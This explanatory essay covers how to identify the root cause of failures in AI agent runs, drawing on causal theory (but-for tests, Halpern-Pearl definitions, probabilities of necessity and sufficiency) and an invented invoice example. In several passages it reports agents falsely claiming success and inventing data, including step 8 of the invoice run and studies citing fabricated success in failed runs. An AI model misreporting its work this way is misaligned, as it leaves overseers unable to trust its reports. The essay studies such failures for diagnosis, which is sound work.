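# Criteria for identifying the root cause of failure in multi-step systems

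## What is an analyst looking for when a multi-step system fails?

Root-cause analysis traces a failure back to the event or condition that produced it. Engineers do it after plane crashes and software outages, hospitals do it after unexpected deaths, and some safety regulations in the United States require it. Failures in multi-step systems seldom have a single root cause, although the name suggests that every failure does. An early mistake may go uncaught because a safeguard is missing, somebody may overlook a warning, and many events may have contributed by the time anything visibly breaks. The analyst has to pick one of them as the root cause, or decline to, and needs a criterion for the choice.

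AI agents often fail in this way, and they leave unusually complete records. The software developer Willison (2025) settled on a short definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. The tools are whatever the surrounding software lets the model use, such as a file reader, a browser or an email account. The model chooses an action, reads the tool's response, and chooses again until it stops or runs out of budget.

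### Runs, errors and first signs

A *run* is the full recorded sequence of steps from the task to the outcome. Many researchers call it a trajectory or trace. A *step* is one action in a run, together with the response it receives. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), the record of a step contains the model's reasoning, its proposed response, the concrete action and the observation that came back. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps came after the one that human annotators marked as the root cause.

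An *error* is a step that was wrong when the agent took it, even if the agent later corrected it. A *failure* is a bad final outcome of the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its study of coding agents that work at a command line. In 71% of the 610 successful runs it examined, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Finding an error in a failed run is therefore not enough to explain the failure.

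It is hard to say what makes a step wrong, because hindsight makes many reasonable steps look foolish. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, set three conditions. The step must commit the agent to something (merely looking at a file does not count), it must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The last condition cannot be meant literally, because it would rule out recovery, which they also measure. They count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake and still solves the task. After a first mistake, 30.5% of runs recovered.

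Engineers used some of these words differently before agents existed. *Survey on Models and Techniques for Root-Cause Analysis* (Solé, Muntés-Mulero and colleagues, 2017) adopts a scheme in which a fault, or root cause, is an event that causes others and that no other event causes. An error is a difference between the system's condition and the correct one, and a failure is an error that people outside the system can observe. This definition of root cause suits a server with a dead disk but suits an agent rather badly, because nearly everything an agent does depends on what it read a moment earlier, so hardly any step in a run counts as uncaused.

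The first visible sign of an error can come long after the error itself. Zhao's group marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs. The median step was 7 for the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure, 12 for lock-in (the step after which they observed no recovery), and 16 for the first observable sign. In one run, the agent issued a command at step 2 that should have moved it into a code repository. The command did not do so and printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent had committed itself to building a website in the wrong directory. No error message appeared until step 23, when the version-control program git reported that there was no repository there.

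The place where a failure shows is a poor guide to where it began. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions, which index the step at which the bad outcome becomes observable separately from the step that decided the run.

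### Four reasons to ask

Attribution means naming the step, agent or condition that caused the failure. An analyst may want to repair the system, assign responsibility, get a warning sooner next time or explain what happened, and in the git run the answer depends on the aim. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives three uses for attribution (debugging, auditing and improving an agent) but goes too far in assuming that the analyst should always look for one early decision.

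An analyst who wants to repair the system looks for something to change. Here that is probably the missing check after step 2, since one more command to print the current directory would have exposed the problem. But the thing to change may not be a step. *CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents in commercial use, starts from the principle that a confirmed failure does not show that the model should change. The trouble may lie in the written procedure the model followed, in a broken tool, or in the program that judged the run. A developer who retrains the model after every failure will end up teaching it to work around a broken tool. Where feasible, the *CARE* procedure reruns the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and it labels causes it cannot isolate as "unknown".

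Responsibility depends on what the agent knew and what it was supposed to do. A command that changes directory normally prints nothing when it works, so an auditor may well forgive step 2. Step 6 is harder to forgive because a git command that should have named the current branch also printed nothing, and the agent still did not investigate. When several agents share the work, the responsible agent may not be the one that took the causal step. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by recording the responsible role and the root step in separate fields.

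For an earlier warning, the analyst needs an event that a monitor can detect while there is still time to act. The silent command at step 2 is close to useless for this. In one failed run in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the alert comes at step 13, seven steps before the verdict of failure at step 20. The step that triggers an alert need not have caused the failure, as long as it is correlated strongly enough with failure. Such events are still hard to find. When Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read unfinished runs, it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point after which they saw no recovery.

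An explanation includes the connections as well as the event, so Solé and colleagues list it as a separate aim from finding the root cause. For the git run, the explanation would be the whole chain from the silence at step 2 to the message at step 23. Sometimes only such a chain describes the failure accurately. In about 43% of the failed runs in Rahman's study, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. If an analyst must name one step in such a run, the choice will be close to arbitrary.

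### Necessary and sufficient causes

Most criteria for a root cause use two terms from logic. An event is *necessary* for a failure if the failure would not have happened without it, and *sufficient* if the failure follows once it has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. Necessity alone is too broad a criterion, because it would count oxygen among the causes of every accountant's mistake, which no auditor does.

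Sufficiency presents a different difficulty because it depends on the *continuation*, meaning what the analyst assumes about the steps that come after an event. A wrong figure in a draft leads to failure if nobody checks the draft, but matters little if somebody does. The analyst might assume that the later steps happen as recorded, that the same agent acts again from that point and perhaps does better, or that everyone behaves ideally from then on. An event can be sufficient for failure under one of these assumptions and harmless under another. Formal tests of causation make both ideas more exact, but the analyst must still choose a continuation.

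### The invoice run

The invoice run is an invented example with invented numbers. An agent has to send a client an invoice for the net total in a file. The run succeeds if the first invoice the client receives has the correct amount, so a later correction does not count. For a step, the table gives the chance that the same agent still succeeds after the step as taken, and the chance that it succeeds if it does that step right.

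| Step | What happens | Chance of success after the step as taken | Chance if the step is done right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | The agent reads the request | 0.80 | – |
| 2 | It types a wrong file name, and the tool reports it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | It opens the right file | 0.80 | – |
| 4 | It reads the gross total instead of the net | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 5 | It skips the required check against the ledger | 0.15 | 0.90 |
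| 6 | It sends the invoice, which nobody can recall | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | The client's system rejects the amount, the first sign of the fatal error | 0 | – |
| 8 | The agent reports success | 0 | 0 |

Steps 1 and 3 have no second figure because the agent did them right, and step 7 has none because the client's system acted there.

An analyst could estimate such figures for a real agent. *HPFA* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to keep everything before a given step, replace that step, and have the model generate the rest again. If an analyst kept the gross total at step 4 and ran the agent from there a hundred times, the client should receive the right amount in about sixty of the runs. A single run would reveal little because agents vary from run to run, which is why Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends several trials of each task.

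The chance of success before a step is the average of the chances after each action the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take that action. Suppose the agent can read only the net or the gross total at step 4. It reads the right one four times in five, since 0.80 = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60. After reading the wrong total, it still runs the ledger check three times in five, since 0.60 = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15. The agent was therefore unlucky twice, in reading the wrong total and then skipping the check, but neither event was especially unlikely.

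The error at step 2 was easier to notice than the one at step 4. The tool reported the wrong file name immediately, the agent opened the right file, and the chance of success didn't change. The gross total at step 4 was a genuine number from the right file, so it triggered no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured a closely related difference. Agents treated the tool's response as faulty in 91.3% of the 936 trials where the tool openly reported an error, but in only 58.8% of the 374 where it returned a plausible but wrong value. In those 374 trials the tool supplied the wrong value, whereas in the invoice run the agent selected it. Misreadings may also take more steps to produce a symptom than other errors do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failures in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and found a median of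 8.5 steps between a misread observation and its symptom, compared with 5 for a fabricated fact. The sample included only ten misreadings, so this evidence is weak.

Step 6 makes recovery impossible because of how the example defines success. If the client only had to receive the correct amount eventually, a second invoice after step 7 could still make the run succeed. Many real actions are just as final. In a run from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent left a finance application at step 14 without opening any of the seven autopay profiles listed there. At step 32 it made up four subscriptions and their prices, and at step 64 it published them in a post that it could not withdraw. The failure first became identifiable at step 64, 50 steps after the agent left the application, which the benchmark treats as the root cause.

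Step 8 is also an error, and it may be the most alarming one for anyone who relies on the agent's reports, but it did not cause the failure. An honest report would have left the chance of success at 0, because the outcome is what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent announces. Zhao's group found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the step beyond which they observed no recovery.

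That leaves four candidates. Step 2 was the first error in the run. Step 4 introduced the wrong amount, which the agent never corrected. Step 5 reduced the chance of success the most, from 0.60 to 0.15. Step 6 made failure certain, and until then the agent could still have sent the right invoice. A different criterion supports each one, so which is the root cause?

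## When does an event count as a cause of the failure?

Before picking a root cause from the four candidates in the invoice run, an analyst needs to know which of them were causes. The usual method is the *but-for test*, which counts an event as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, trace the idea to David Hume in 1748 and call the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits.

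The test works well on the invoice run if the analyst first decides how the run would have continued after the corrected step. If the agent's other choices stay as recorded, and the ledger check would have exposed the wrong total, then steps 4, 5 and 6 were all causes. Reading the net total at step 4 would have led the agent to send the right amount at step 6, even without the check. Running the check at step 5 would have caught the mistake in time. Success requires only that the invoice show the right amount at step 6, so correcting that step would also have been enough. Steps 2 and 8 were not causes, because correcting either one would not have changed the outcome. There is good reason not to assume that the agent would have behaved ideally from step 2 onwards. It would then never have misread the total, so even the mistyped file name would pass the test.

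The but-for test fails in two kinds of cases. In *overdetermination*, two errors both occur, and either alone would have been enough to cause the failure. In *preemption*, one event produces the failure, but a backup would have produced the same failure without it. Either way, the failure would still have happened without any one of these events, so the test counts none of them as a cause, even though something plainly caused the failure.

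### Two counterexamples in equations

A *structural causal model* describes such cases precisely. It has variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. An equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Low air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer, but pushing the needle down does not lower the air pressure. Some variables take their values from outside the model. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the analyst replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, which is called an *intervention*, and solves the model again with the other equations unchanged.

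For the invoice run, let G = 1 if the agent reads the gross total, K = 1 if it skips the check, and F = 1 if the client receives a wrong invoice. Then F = min(G, K), which is 1 only when both errors occur. Both occurred in this run. Setting either G or K to 0 makes F = 0, so each error passes the but-for test.

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) illustrates overdetermination with a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1), and the forest burns (FF = 1). The wood is so dry that either one alone would have started the fire, so the equation is FF = max(L, MD). Without the lightning, the fire still starts, since max(0, 1) = 1, and the same is true without the match, so neither event passes the but-for test. If the wood were wet enough that a fire needed both, the equation would be FF = min(L, MD), as in the invoice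 run, and both events would pass.

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate preemption with a poisoning. An assassin poisons a drink (A = 1). A backup is ready (R = 1) and will poison the drink (B = 1) only if the assassin does not. The victim dies (D = 1) if either of them acts:

- B = (1 − A) × R
- D = max(A, B)

In the story A = 1 and R = 1, so B = 0 and D = 1. If we set A to 0, the backup steps in, B becomes 1, and the victim still dies. By the but-for test, then, the poison the victim drank did not kill him. Something similar could happen in software if an agent passed on a wrong price, but a fallback script would have filled in the same wrong price if the agent had passed on nothing.

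Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that defining causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the model's equations describe the results of all possible interventions, whatever actually happened. The equation for a forest fire, for example, is the same on a day when nothing burns. Deciding whether lightning caused a particular fire requires a definition of causation as well as the equations.

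### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published such a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The idea behind the 2015 version is to run the but-for test while holding some of the other facts as they really were. Let X = x stand for the suspected cause, which may combine several events, and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if it meets three conditions:

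- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W (possibly empty) and an alternative value x′ such that, if W stays at the values it actually had and X changes to x′, φ does not happen.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC3 removes padding. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then so did dropping a match and sneezing.

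The assassin's act now meets AC2. The backup did not poison the drink, so we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. Then D = max(0, 0) = 0, and the victim lives. The backup's readiness does not meet AC2, because the victim still dies of the assassin's poison when we set R to 0. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that, since the assassin did act.

The result is less intuitive for the forest fire. If the lightning is removed and the match stays as it was, the forest still burns, so the lightning alone fails AC2. The match alone fails for the same reason. Removing both prevents the fire, so the cause is the lightning and the match together, and Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*. This should be useful to anyone who wants to repair a system, because the definition distinguishes wet wood, where preventing either event prevents the fire, from dry wood,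 where both must be prevented. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each event is a cause by itself in both cases.

The older versions differ because they let the analyst assume, within limits, that things happened differently. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of the gun is a cause of the death, because the analyst may assume that B fired and C did not. The 2005 revision added a condition that removes this result. The result cannot arise under the 2015 version, because the analyst may not change the fact that B did not shoot when testing whether A's action was a cause. An agent's log may well contain errors that, like A's loading of the gun, did not contribute to the outcome, such as a faulty draft that no later step used.

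Halpern also considers causes that add up. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company passes the but-for test. If it takes 50, the two companies together are the cause. If it takes 80, only company A is a cause, since B's share made no difference. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor even then, and he leaves that to separate measures of responsibility and blame.

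Any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so the definitions keep the causes this test identifies and add others. Halpern does not claim to have proved his definition correct, and he doubts that anyone could. He supports it by showing that it gives sensible answers in many difficult examples, which is weaker support than readers might expect from the formal notation.

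### Accounts built on sufficiency

The philosopher J. L. Mackie and the legal scholar Richard Wright began with a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome and asked what each condition contributes to the set's sufficiency.

Mackie calls a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his example, a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit is insufficient because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It is a necessary part of that set of conditions because the others would not have started a fire without it. The set is sufficient but unnecessary, since houses burn down for other reasons too. Wright's *NESS test* (for "necessary element of a sufficient set") turns a similar idea into a rule for lawsuits. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element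 of some set of conditions that were all actually present and together sufficient for the harm.

Both accounts handle overdetermination easily. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen are enough for a fire, and without the lightning the other two are not, so the lightning is a cause. The same argument works for the match. Each event counts as a cause on its own, as it did under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) built a definition on Wright's test and found conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. All the examples that he and Pearl had considered meet those conditions, which explains the agreement here.

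Preemption is harder for these accounts. In a story of Wright's that Halpern and Hitchcock retell, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The lethal dose was present and looks sufficient for death. To conclude that Paula did not cause the death, the analyst has to add to the set of conditions containing the poison that nothing else kills Victoria first. That condition was not met. The analyst therefore gets the right answer only by describing the sufficient set in enough detail, including the timing.

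Khan and Soutchanski (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, build the timing in, and they do it for recorded sequences of actions, which makes their version the closest to a run. In their example, a car ends up in the hands of hackers after seven actions:

1. A travelling hacker takes over the car remotely.
2. The car's recovery system regains control.
3. The car installs a security patch.
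4. The driver goes to an intersection where a second hacker is waiting.
5. The second hacker breaks in by intercepting the signal of the key fob.
6. The hackers erase the patch.
7. The travelling hacker attacks remotely again.

On their account, a cause must contribute to the effect without being preempted by another event, and its contribution must last to the end of the record. The key-fob attack meets these conditions. So does the drive, because the second hacker could reach only cars at his own intersection. The first remote attack does not, because its effect was gone after action 2. Neither does the last one, because the hackers already controlled the car. Requiring the effect to last makes sense for agents, because they recover from many of their errors. This requirement would exclude the mistyped file name at step 2 of the invoice run.

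### The choice of variables

All these verdicts are relative to a model, and somebody has to choose its variables. Halpern shows how much the choice can matter by modelling the same forest fire, with dry wood, in three ways. With only the variables L (lightning), MD (match dropped) and FF (forest fire), the cause is the lightning and the match together. The second model adds three variables for whether the fire was started by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. Here the lightning is a cause on its own, because "lightning only" and "match only" were both actually 0, and if they are held at 0 while the lightning is removed, there is no fire. The match is a cause on its own for the same reason. The third model adds just one variable, "match only", to the original three. In this model the lightning is the sole cause, and the match is not even part of a cause.

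Halpern considers this a merit. A modeller who includes a variable for the way the fire started evidently cares about it, and the answer should reflect that. But the arsonist's lawyer could choose whichever of the three models best suited the defence. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) acknowledges that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl had already conceded that the choice of model is subjective and depends partly on what the model is for.

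Halpern and Hitchcock replied in the 2011 paper that the subjectivity has limits. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and anyone can in principle check them by intervening. They also suggest several grounds for rationally criticizing the choice of variables.

In one example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering cannot distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. To identify Suzy's throw as the cause, the model needs a variable whose value would have been different if Billy had broken the bottle, such as whether Billy's rock hit it. Lawyers do something similar when they show which side of the body a bullet entered. For an agent, that variable might be which of two tools supplied the number on the invoice.

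An analyst must also be able to set each variable independently of the others. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot both be variables in one model, because no intervention could make Martha say hello loudly without saying hello.

Events at different times need separate variables. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and will start a fire if he goes. If a single variable represents "the forest burns", the equations contradict each other, because he goes only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if he goes. Using separate variables for May and June removes the contradiction. Similarly, when an agent edits a file several times, whether the file was correct at step 4 and whether it was correct at step 20 are separate variables.

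Halpern and Hitchcock propose a test of stability. If the verdict keeps changing as the modeller adds variables, the opposing side may fairly object to any one model. If the verdict stops changing after a certain point, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached there.

These rules exclude carelessly built models, but they do not obviously settle the forest fire case. All three of Halpern's models correctly predict whether the forest burns for every combination of lightning and match. They differ in how much detail they include about how it burned, and the choice of detail still depends on what the analyst wants to know.

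### What counts as normal

Even with the variables fixed, the equations may not be enough to identify a cause. For example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. Few people would say the antidote saved him. Yet he survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. The equations have the same form, so a definition that uses only equations gives the same result in both cases. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of survival. Under the 2015 version, it is part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

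Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) address this problem by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. When testing a cause, the analyst may consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one. Counting the antidote as a cause requires considering a situation with poison in the coffee and no antidote. Poison and antidote are both unusual in coffee, so this situation and the actual one are abnormal in different ways and can't be ranked against each other. The analyst therefore can't consider it, and the antidote doesn't count as a cause. The ranking also allows for degrees of causation, since a cause is better the more normal the situation that reveals it. On their view, what people call "the" cause is usually the best one.

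For agents, the ranking matters most when the possible causes are omissions. In another of their examples, a homeowner is away in hot weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if that neighbour or any other had watered them. Most people would blame only a neighbour who had promised to do it, and a promise affects the ranking because it makes watering the normal thing to do. In the invoice run, the agent skipped the ledger check at step 5, but it could also have prevented the failure in other ways, such as by comparing the amount with the original contract. Each of these omissions was a cause under the but-for test, but the skipped ledger check ranks above the others because the check was required.

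Experiments provide evidence that people judge this way. Knobe and Fraser told subjects about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, subjects on average agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2), although the problem depended equally on both. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take a pen, his rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant's conduct was the same.

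Philosophers have objected that letting norms affect what counts as a cause confuses causes with the causes people care to mention. David Lewis called such selection "invidious discrimination" and gave no account of its principles. On his view, the oxygen is as much a cause of a fire as the match is. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already supply the objective part, which treats all causes alike. They see actual causation as a more specialised notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility or find something to correct, so they don't find it surprising that norms affect it.

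A more practical worry, which they raise themselves, is that a modeller can now defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every alternative. They answer that a ranking needs reasons just as the variables do, and that these may come from statistics, morality, institutional rules, or how a part is supposed to function. They also usefully require that the analyst be able to tell whether someone broke the norm before deciding what caused the outcome, which rules out norms like "don't cause problems". For an agent, this allows "check the ledger before sending" but not "get the invoice right". The reply is convincing where an agent has written procedures, but where the instructions don't cover a case, whoever ranks the situations comes close to deciding what counts as a cause.

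### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The models so far have been deterministic: once the background conditions are fixed, the equations give a single outcome. Agents do not behave so regularly, and the one in the invoice run skips the ledger check only some of the time. For uncertain cases, Pearl defined two probabilities in 1999, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, restate and show how to estimate:

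- The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies when the error and the failure both occurred. It is the chance that the failure would not have occurred without the error.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies when neither occurred. It is the chance that the error, had it occurred, would have produced the failure.

Nobody can observe the same run both with and without an error, so these probabilities do not follow from the frequency of failures alone. They do follow under two assumptions. One is *no confounding*: whether the error occurs is unrelated to how the run would turn out with it or without it. The other is *monotonicity*: the error never rescues a run that would otherwise have failed. Write r₁ for the risk of failure with the error and r₀ for the risk without it. Then

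PN = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ and PS = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

Suppose a hundred runs reach step 4 and fail at the invented rates. If the agent mistakenly reads the gross total in all of them, 40 fail. If it correctly reads the net total in all of them, 15 fail. By monotonicity, those 15 are among the 40, so the other 25 fail only if the agent misreads the total. Of the 40 runs that fail after a misreading, 25 would have succeeded without it, so PN is 25/40, or 0.63. Of the 85 that succeed after a correct reading, 25 would have failed with the misreading, so PS is 25/85, or 0.29. The table shows the same calculation for every error in the run.

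| Step | Error | Risk of failure with the error | Risk if the step is done right | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong file name | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Gross total instead of net | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Skipped ledger check | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 6 | Wrong invoice sent | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | False report of success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined |

An error can be fairly necessary for a failure and still far from sufficient. When a run fails after a misreading at step 4, it would probably have succeeded without the misreading, but most runs that succeed without a misreading would still have succeeded with one. The probability of necessity (PN) therefore doesn't show that misread totals usually lead to wrong invoices. The skipped check at step 5 has both a high PN and a high probability of sufficiency (PS), but only in runs that already contain the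 misread total. At step 8 the PS is undefined because it is calculated over successful runs, and no run can succeed from there.

Step 4 passes the but-for test but has a PN of 0.63 because the two measures treat the agent's later choices differently. The but-for test kept those choices as recorded, and an agent that simply passed on the net total would have sent the right amount. The probabilities behind the PN come from letting the same agent act again from step 4, and in 15% of those runs something else goes wrong.

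American courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm before holding someone responsible. Tian and Pearl explain that, when there is no confounding and r₁ is more than twice r₀, the PN is above one half, so the harm would probably not have occurred without the exposure. At step 4 the risk rises by a factor of about 2.7, which would meet the courts' test.

The assumption of no confounding is safe in the invoice run, because both figures for a step start from the same earlier steps and differ only in what the agent does next. It may not hold in a log of ordinary runs. For example, a badly laid out file may cause an agent to misread the total and make other mistakes too, which will make the misreading look more harmful than it is.

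Confounding can also hide a cause, as Tian and Pearl show with invented data about a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people who take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who do not, and the simple formula gives a PN of only 0.125. Outside the experiment, 1,000 people choose to take the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 choose not to and 28 of them die. The experiment's figures imply that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed both users who died, and the correct PN is 1.

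Monotonicity is harder to defend for agents. A wrong total might look odd enough to prompt a check that uncovers another mistake, in which case the run succeeds because of the error. Without monotonicity, the risks give only a range for each probability. For step 4, PN is between 0.63 and 1, and PS is between 0.29 and 0.47. The formulas give the lowest value in each range, so the misreading's PN is at least as high as the table shows.

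Outside textbook cases, the result is usually a range like this. *Probabilities of Causation and Root Cause Analysis with Quasi-Markovian Models* (Laurentino, Cozman and colleagues, 2025) uses PN and PS to rank chains of causes behind failures in microservices, the small programs that make up a large online service. Because of hidden common causes, it can usually give only upper and lower bounds, which take a lot of computation. The paper also defines simpler "weak" versions, which are the chance of success if the analyst forces the step to be right and the chance of failure if the analyst forces the error. For step 4 these are 0.85 and 0.40.

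A deeper difficulty is that Tian and Pearl assume hidden facts settle in advance how each run would end with and without the error, so chance reflects only our ignorance of those facts. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drop this assumption and let the mechanism itself be random. Monotonicity then becomes a very strong condition, because it requires that in every hidden state either the error guarantees failure or its absence guarantees success. Watson and Beckers replace it with the weaker condition that the error never lowers the chance of failure. For step 4, their formulas give a PN between 0.63 and 0.93 and a PS between 0.29 and 0.44. If there are no hidden variables, PN and PS become single numbers again, equal to Laurentino's weak versions.

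Those single numbers can mislead in a long run. If the model contains only the typing error at step 2 and the final outcome, the PN of step 2 would be 0.80, even though typing the right file name would have changed nothing. The PN is high only because the agent gets a fresh attempt at everything that follows and usually succeeds. In Watson and Beckers' approach, a variable keeps its recorded value as long as the variables it depends on keep theirs. Once the model also records that the agent had the right file open at step 3, correcting the file name changes nothing afterward, and the PN of step 2 falls to 0. Tian and Pearl had warned that PN and PS are too crude for scenarios with several stages, and that a definition of causation must include the process between cause and effect.

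## Which of the many causes is the root cause?

Steps 4, 5 and 6 of the invoice run all pass the but-for test, and so do many things outside the run. The client would not have received a wrong invoice if nobody had ordered anything, if the file had not listed a gross total, or if the company had left its invoices to a clerk. Each of these causes has its own causes, so an analyst could keep tracing backwards indefinitely.

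Courts face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) describes a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The patient has a child, and the child later commits a murder. Without the doctor's negligence the victim would be alive, but the doctor is plainly not responsible for the death.

To call one cause the root, an analyst has to decide how far back to trace the causes and which branches to follow. Accident investigators have long used rules of thumb for this, which statisticians and computer scientists have tried to replace with definitions.

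### Where investigators stop

The engineer Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that anyone who looks for the causes of an accident depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop. Investigators rarely state the rule. They may stop because they have no more information, because they have reached an unusual but familiar event that seems to explain the rest, or because they have reached something they know how to fix. For example, an investigator will probably accept a pump failure as the cause if pumps of that type fail now and then. But if so much depended on the pump that no sensible designer would have chosen it, the investigator will go on to examine the designer's decision.

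What counts as familiar depends on the investigator's job and on the fashion of the time. Rasmussen observed that investigators had tended to find technical faults at first and human errors later, and he expected them to turn next to designers and managers. The investigator's purpose also matters. Someone who wants to assign blame looks for a person who made a mistake while in control of their actions, whereas someone who wants to improve the system looks for a cure. The cure may lie in something ordinary, because breaking any link in the chain, even one that works normally every day, would have prevented the accident.

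*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, in aviation, industry and medicine, the search for causes tends to stop at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently and changed the outcome. In the invoice run, a search like this would stop at step 6, where the agent could still have sent the right amount. That answer is true but of little use, because it does not explain where the wrong amount came from.

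The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found two principles behind everyday judgments about causes, which *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray, 1986) explains with hurricanes. First, people prefer abnormal conditions to normal ones as causes. If a hurricane strikes a region that has never had one, people say the hurricane caused the damage, but if hurricanes are common there, they say the cause was the residents' failure to protect their houses. Second, people favour deliberate human acts as causes. If a neighbour knew that the storm was coming and weakened the bracing of a roof, people say the neighbour caused the collapse. People readily trace a series of events back to an abnormal condition or a deliberate act, but are reluctant to trace it any further.

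Dray points out that somebody has to choose the standard for what is abnormal. When a famine follows a drought, a local peasant may blame the drought, because the crops are adequate in a year of ordinary rain. Officials of a world food authority may blame the government for not storing food, because droughts are common enough that it should have prepared. People could disagree about the invoice run in the same way. A client who has received one wrong invoice will see the misreading as abnormal. A developer who knows that the agent misreads one total in five will expect misreadings, and will see it as abnormal that nothing stopped this one. The principle about deliberate acts helps less with software agents, although it would give a clear answer if an attacker had planted the wrong total in the file.

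Factories often use a simpler rule, the *five whys*. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, taught engineers to ask "why?" five times. In his best-known example, a machine stopped because an overload blew a fuse. The machine was overloaded because a bearing was badly lubricated, and the bearing was badly lubricated because the lubrication pump was weak. The pump was weak because its shaft was worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. If an engineer had stopped at the first answer and only replaced the fuse, it would have blown again.

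The choice to ask "why" five times is arbitrary, and a single line of questions hides other causes. The client received the wrong amount because the agent sent the gross total. The agent sent it both because it had read the wrong figure and because it had skipped the check that would have exposed the mistake. Following the first reason might lead an analyst to a badly laid-out file, and following the second to an invoicing tool that does not enforce the check.

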